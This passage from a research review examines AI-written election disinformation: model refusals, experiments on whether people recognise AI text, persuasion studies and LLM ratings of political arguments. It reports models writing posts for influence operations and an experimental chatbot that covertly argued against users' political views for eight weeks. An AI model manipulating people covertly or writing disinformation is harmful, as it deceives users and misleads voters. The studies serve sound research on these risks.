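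Refusals can also block some of the worst content even when an operation continues. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company's models refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident but wrote many of the same operators' other posts.

The case for refusal is strongest when a request would be harmful whoever made it. Requests for false voting information mostly fit this description, since such information has few honest uses, but the models tested with DisElect refused them about half as often as requests for false claims about MPs. One difficulty is that polling arrangements change, so a model without current information can't always detect a wrong date. Voter identification rules are easier to check, and prompts about them were among those that the three cautious models refused most.

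## What people can detect, and what they think of AI

### The humanness experiments

The refusal tests measured which models will write text for a disinformation operation. Williams and colleagues ran three online experiments between March and June 2024, each with 780 UK adults, to test whether the text would fool people.

Two experiments used a false claim that an MP had misused campaign funds, written from a left-wing perspective in one and a right-wing perspective in the other. The third used a false claim that the date of local elections had changed, written from a right-wing perspective, and all its participants lived in London. The team chose claims that the models rarely refused to write about. It also picked the MP who had drawn the fewest refusals, then hid the MP's name from participants.

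Each of the 13 models wrote 15 texts for each of the four stages of the operation (news item, account biography, post and reply). A separate research team with good general knowledge of the subject also wrote 15 texts per stage. Each of the 780 participants saw AI texts from only one model. At each stage, they read its 15 texts and the 15 human ones in random order and labelled each as human or AI, so each person judged 60 AI texts and 60 human texts in total. About 60 people judged each AI text.

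The main measure is humanness:

humanness = times participants labelled AI items "human" / all labels they gave to AI items

If 36 of 60 people think a machine-written tweet is by a person, its humanness is 60%.

Nine of the 13 models had an average humanness above 50%. Llama 3 did best with 62%, followed by Gemini 1.0 Pro with 59%. The two oldest models, GPT-2 and T5, did worst, and across all 13 the correlation between a model's age and its humanness was −0.82. About 19% of Llama 3's texts had a humanness of at least 75%, so an operator who picked out the most convincing texts could do better than the model's average.

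Refusals lowered the scores of Llama 2 and Gemma. When either model declined to write a tweet, participants saw the refusal instead, which is easy to recognise as AI. In the left-wing MP experiment, where neither model refused, Llama 2 came third of the 13, and the odds of a participant calling one of its items human were 3.2 times the odds for GPT-2. In the right-wing MP experiment, they were only 0.6 times the odds for GPT-2. Because refusals caused this drop, Llama 2's average is a poor measure of how convincing its text is when it complies.

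Average humanness was 53% in the left-wing MP experiment, 48% in the right-wing one and 44% in the London one. Local details may not fully explain the gap between the left-wing and London experiments, because the London texts were also written from a right-wing perspective. The London average was only four percentage points below that of the other right-wing experiment. The sample could explain a little of that difference, because London participants leaned further left, and participants further to the right were slightly more likely to take right-wing texts for human writing.

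Repetition probably also mattered. Models that produced more similar texts scored lower on humanness, most clearly in the London experiment (a correlation of −0.65). Participants read 15 versions of the same message from one model, so they could notice recurring phrases. A moderator looking at a whole network of accounts can also do this, unlike someone who sees a single post.

Age, gender, education and politics made little difference to whether people labelled an item human. The largest of these effects was for politics in the London experiment, where being one standard deviation further to the right raised the odds of a "human" label by 12%. For someone with a 50% chance of calling an item human, that is a rise to about 53%.

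### Does 50% mean that people can't tell?

According to the paper's abstract, almost all the models released since 2022 produced content "indiscernible by human evaluators over 50% of the time". But how often people label AI writing as human can't alone show whether they can tell the difference, because that also depends on how often they label human writing as human. The test below is not in the paper.

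Suppose a participant labels 30 of the 60 AI items as human, which is a humanness of 50%. If they also label 30 of the 60 human items as human, they have got 60 of 120 right, and could have done as well by tossing a coin. If they instead label 42 of the human items (70%) as human, they have got 30 + 42 = 72 right, or 60%. They are detecting something, though humanness is 50% in both cases. In general, with equal numbers of each kind:

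share correct = 50% + (human items called human − AI items called human) / 2

A model's humanness score should be compared with the score of the human texts shown beside it. Averaged over the experiments, only Llama 3 and Gemini scored higher than the human texts. People who judged those two models did worse than chance, because they took the machine's text for human writing more often than they did the human texts. This happened in both MP experiments but not in the London one.

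For the other 11 models, participants called the human texts human at least as often as they did the AI texts. Seven of these models still had a humanness above 50%, so participants judging them must have labelled more than half of all the texts as human, and they did at least as well as chance. "Indiscernible" is only right for those seven if participants called human and AI texts human at nearly the same rate, which a humanness above 50% doesn't establish.

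The 50% threshold would make sense if every participant had labelled exactly half the items as human. Williams and colleagues expected roughly this, though they didn't tell participants how many items were AI-written. Each extra AI item labelled human would then have meant one fewer human item labelled human, so a humanness of 50% would be exactly chance and every model above it would beat the human texts. But nine models were above 50% and only two beat the human texts, so participants did not split their labels evenly.

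The more human a model's texts seemed to participants, the less human the human-written texts beside them tended to seem, with a correlation of −0.92 across the models. Williams and colleagues suggest that convincing AI text may start to undermine trust in genuine writing, but acknowledge that their design partly explains the correlation. I would not put much weight on it as evidence of lost trust, since people who expect a fixed share of AI items will produce a negative correlation anyway, and participants may have partly judged the texts this way. A better test would compare how people judge the same human texts with and without AI texts around them.

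People who can detect AI writing better than chance may still be wrong about most of the posts they suspect. The participant above who gets 60% right labels 50% of AI items and 30% of human items as AI. If one in 20 posts in a social media feed is AI-written, only about 8% of the posts this person suspects will be AI-written.

### Who can tell, and whether machines can

People were also poor at recognising AI-written text in most other experiments. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews, summarises some of this earlier work. In one test, people judging self-descriptions were right 50–52% of the time, and in another, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. But people who use LLMs daily for writing identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy.

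The weak demographic effects in the Turing experiments don't rule out that experienced users were much better than everyone else at detecting AI-written text. Williams and colleagues asked participants about their digital literacy and familiarity with technology, but their regression covers only age, gender, education and politics.

The newer *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) found that people placed text from OpenAI's GPT-4o almost exactly midway between human and machine. They identified false AI-written items as AI 58.6% of the time, compared with 44.6% for truthful ones. An operation that mixes ordinary, accurate posts with its false ones might therefore be harder to notice. However, people may just be more likely to attribute anything that looks false to AI, which would make the difference weaker evidence of their ability to recognise AI writing.

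AI models have become much better at identifying AI-written text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models to judge both who wrote a text and whose ideas it contained. GPT-4o got both right 27% of the time, compared with 91% for current frontier models. This makes automated screening by platforms more promising than asking readers to spot fakes, though false alarms would still be a problem where AI text is rare.

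### Passing as human and changing minds

The Turing experiments measured humanness, not whether people believed the text. Participants knew that the content was fictional, and nobody asked them whether it had changed their views. Williams and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that came closer to measuring belief, in which 697 people judged whether tweets were true. They scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets written by people and 0.89 at recognising those written by GPT-3, so GPT-3's false tweets were slightly more misleading.

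In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. Kobi Hackenburg also worked on the DisElect paper. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. Compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political, the AI moved opinion by about 13 percentage points and elite debaters moved it by about 8. The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research.

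Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write at a human speed and length. People rated this version 7.5 points more human-like, but it was 4.2 points less persuasive and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. It was probably less persuasive because it made fewer arguments, not because it seemed more human. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the restricted one made about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well.

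People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of claims that were false (0.05). For someone planning disinformation, having false claims go unnoticed may be more useful than a human-sounding style. But when the team contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

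These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

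The covert chatbot had to wait for people to raise the subject, so its small effect may be due as much to how rarely they did so as to the quality of its arguments. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. This seems right for chatbots, and fake posts have a similar problem getting attention.

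But neither study tested short fake posts like those in DisElect. False voting information also doesn't need to change anyone's political opinions to have an effect. Someone who believes the wrong polling date may miss the election, and the belief only has to last until polling day. The evidence on persuasion is therefore more reassuring about the false claims about MPs than about the false voting information.

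### Placing political arguments from left to right

In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson and colleagues used 22 LLMs to rate the political positions of 23,228 arguments from 30 episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme, and checked the results against human judgements. Each LLM scored every argument five times from 0 (left) to 100 (right), or marked it as not political.

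The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much raters disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

As with Cohen's kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. If two raters disagree on 20% of items when chance would produce 50% disagreement, alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

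The abstract reports moderate agreement between humans and models on single judgements (0.578) but much stronger agreement on rankings (0.86 for the best model). The proposed explanation is that people find it hard to place one item on a scale, but easier to say which of two items is further along it. This idea is well established in psychology, but the two numbers are a poor test of it.

According to the results section, agreement among the models was 0.578 on arguments they were confident about, and median agreement between humans and models on those arguments was 0.424. Participants only judged whether an argument was political. None of them scored an argument from left to right, so the study didn't compare human and model judgments of political position. People disagreed a lot even on the simpler question, with an alpha of 0.305, which limits how well any model could match them.

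For the rankings, 936 people compared pairs drawn from 100 arguments that human annotators had unanimously called political. Half of the judgements asked which argument was more left-wing and half asked which was more right-wing. Robinson and colleagues turned the answers into a ranking using a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument i a strength θᵢ so that:

P(i is further right than j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

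They made similar rankings from the models' scores. The figure of 0.86 covers only pairs on which both humans and models were confident. Across all 934 pairs, agreement between individual models and humans ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. The human rankings from the "more left-wing" and "more right-wing" questions agreed with each other at 0.889.

Pooling judgements probably explains much of the improvement. Each argument appeared in about 19 pairs, and each pair received six judgements, so an argument's place in the ranking is based on over 100 judgements, compared with three per argument in the first task. Individual comparisons were not especially consistent. All three people judging a pair gave the same answer for only 28% of pairs when asked which argument was more left-wing, and 22.5% when asked which was more right-wing.

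The models' scores are still useful for putting a large set of arguments in rough order, but they are much less reliable for comparing two particular arguments. Across all pairs, the best model had a Macro-F1 of only 0.645 for predicting which argument people would place further right, compared with 0.5 for the random baseline. About a third of the pairs were close calls, with both arguments placed by the models in the same tenth of the scale.

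### Public attitudes

Williams's publications listed above don't include a survey of public attitudes to AI, but colleagues have worked on several related ones. Enock and Johansson's 2023 survey covered online harms, not AI. A 2025 survey by the Turing and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, found that 40% of the UK public had used an LLM. In that survey, 63% saw LLMs as beneficial and 47% were concerned about them. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 77% were enthusiastic about LLMs' possible benefits and 70% were worried about their risks, so many people were both. Between 63% and 70% trusted LLMs at least somewhat for information on subjects including elections, and respondents generally trusted them more than newspapers, television or social media. These figures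 may be too favourable to AI. Enock and Margetts matched their online sample to the population by age, gender and region, but 93% of respondents had used an LLM, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC.
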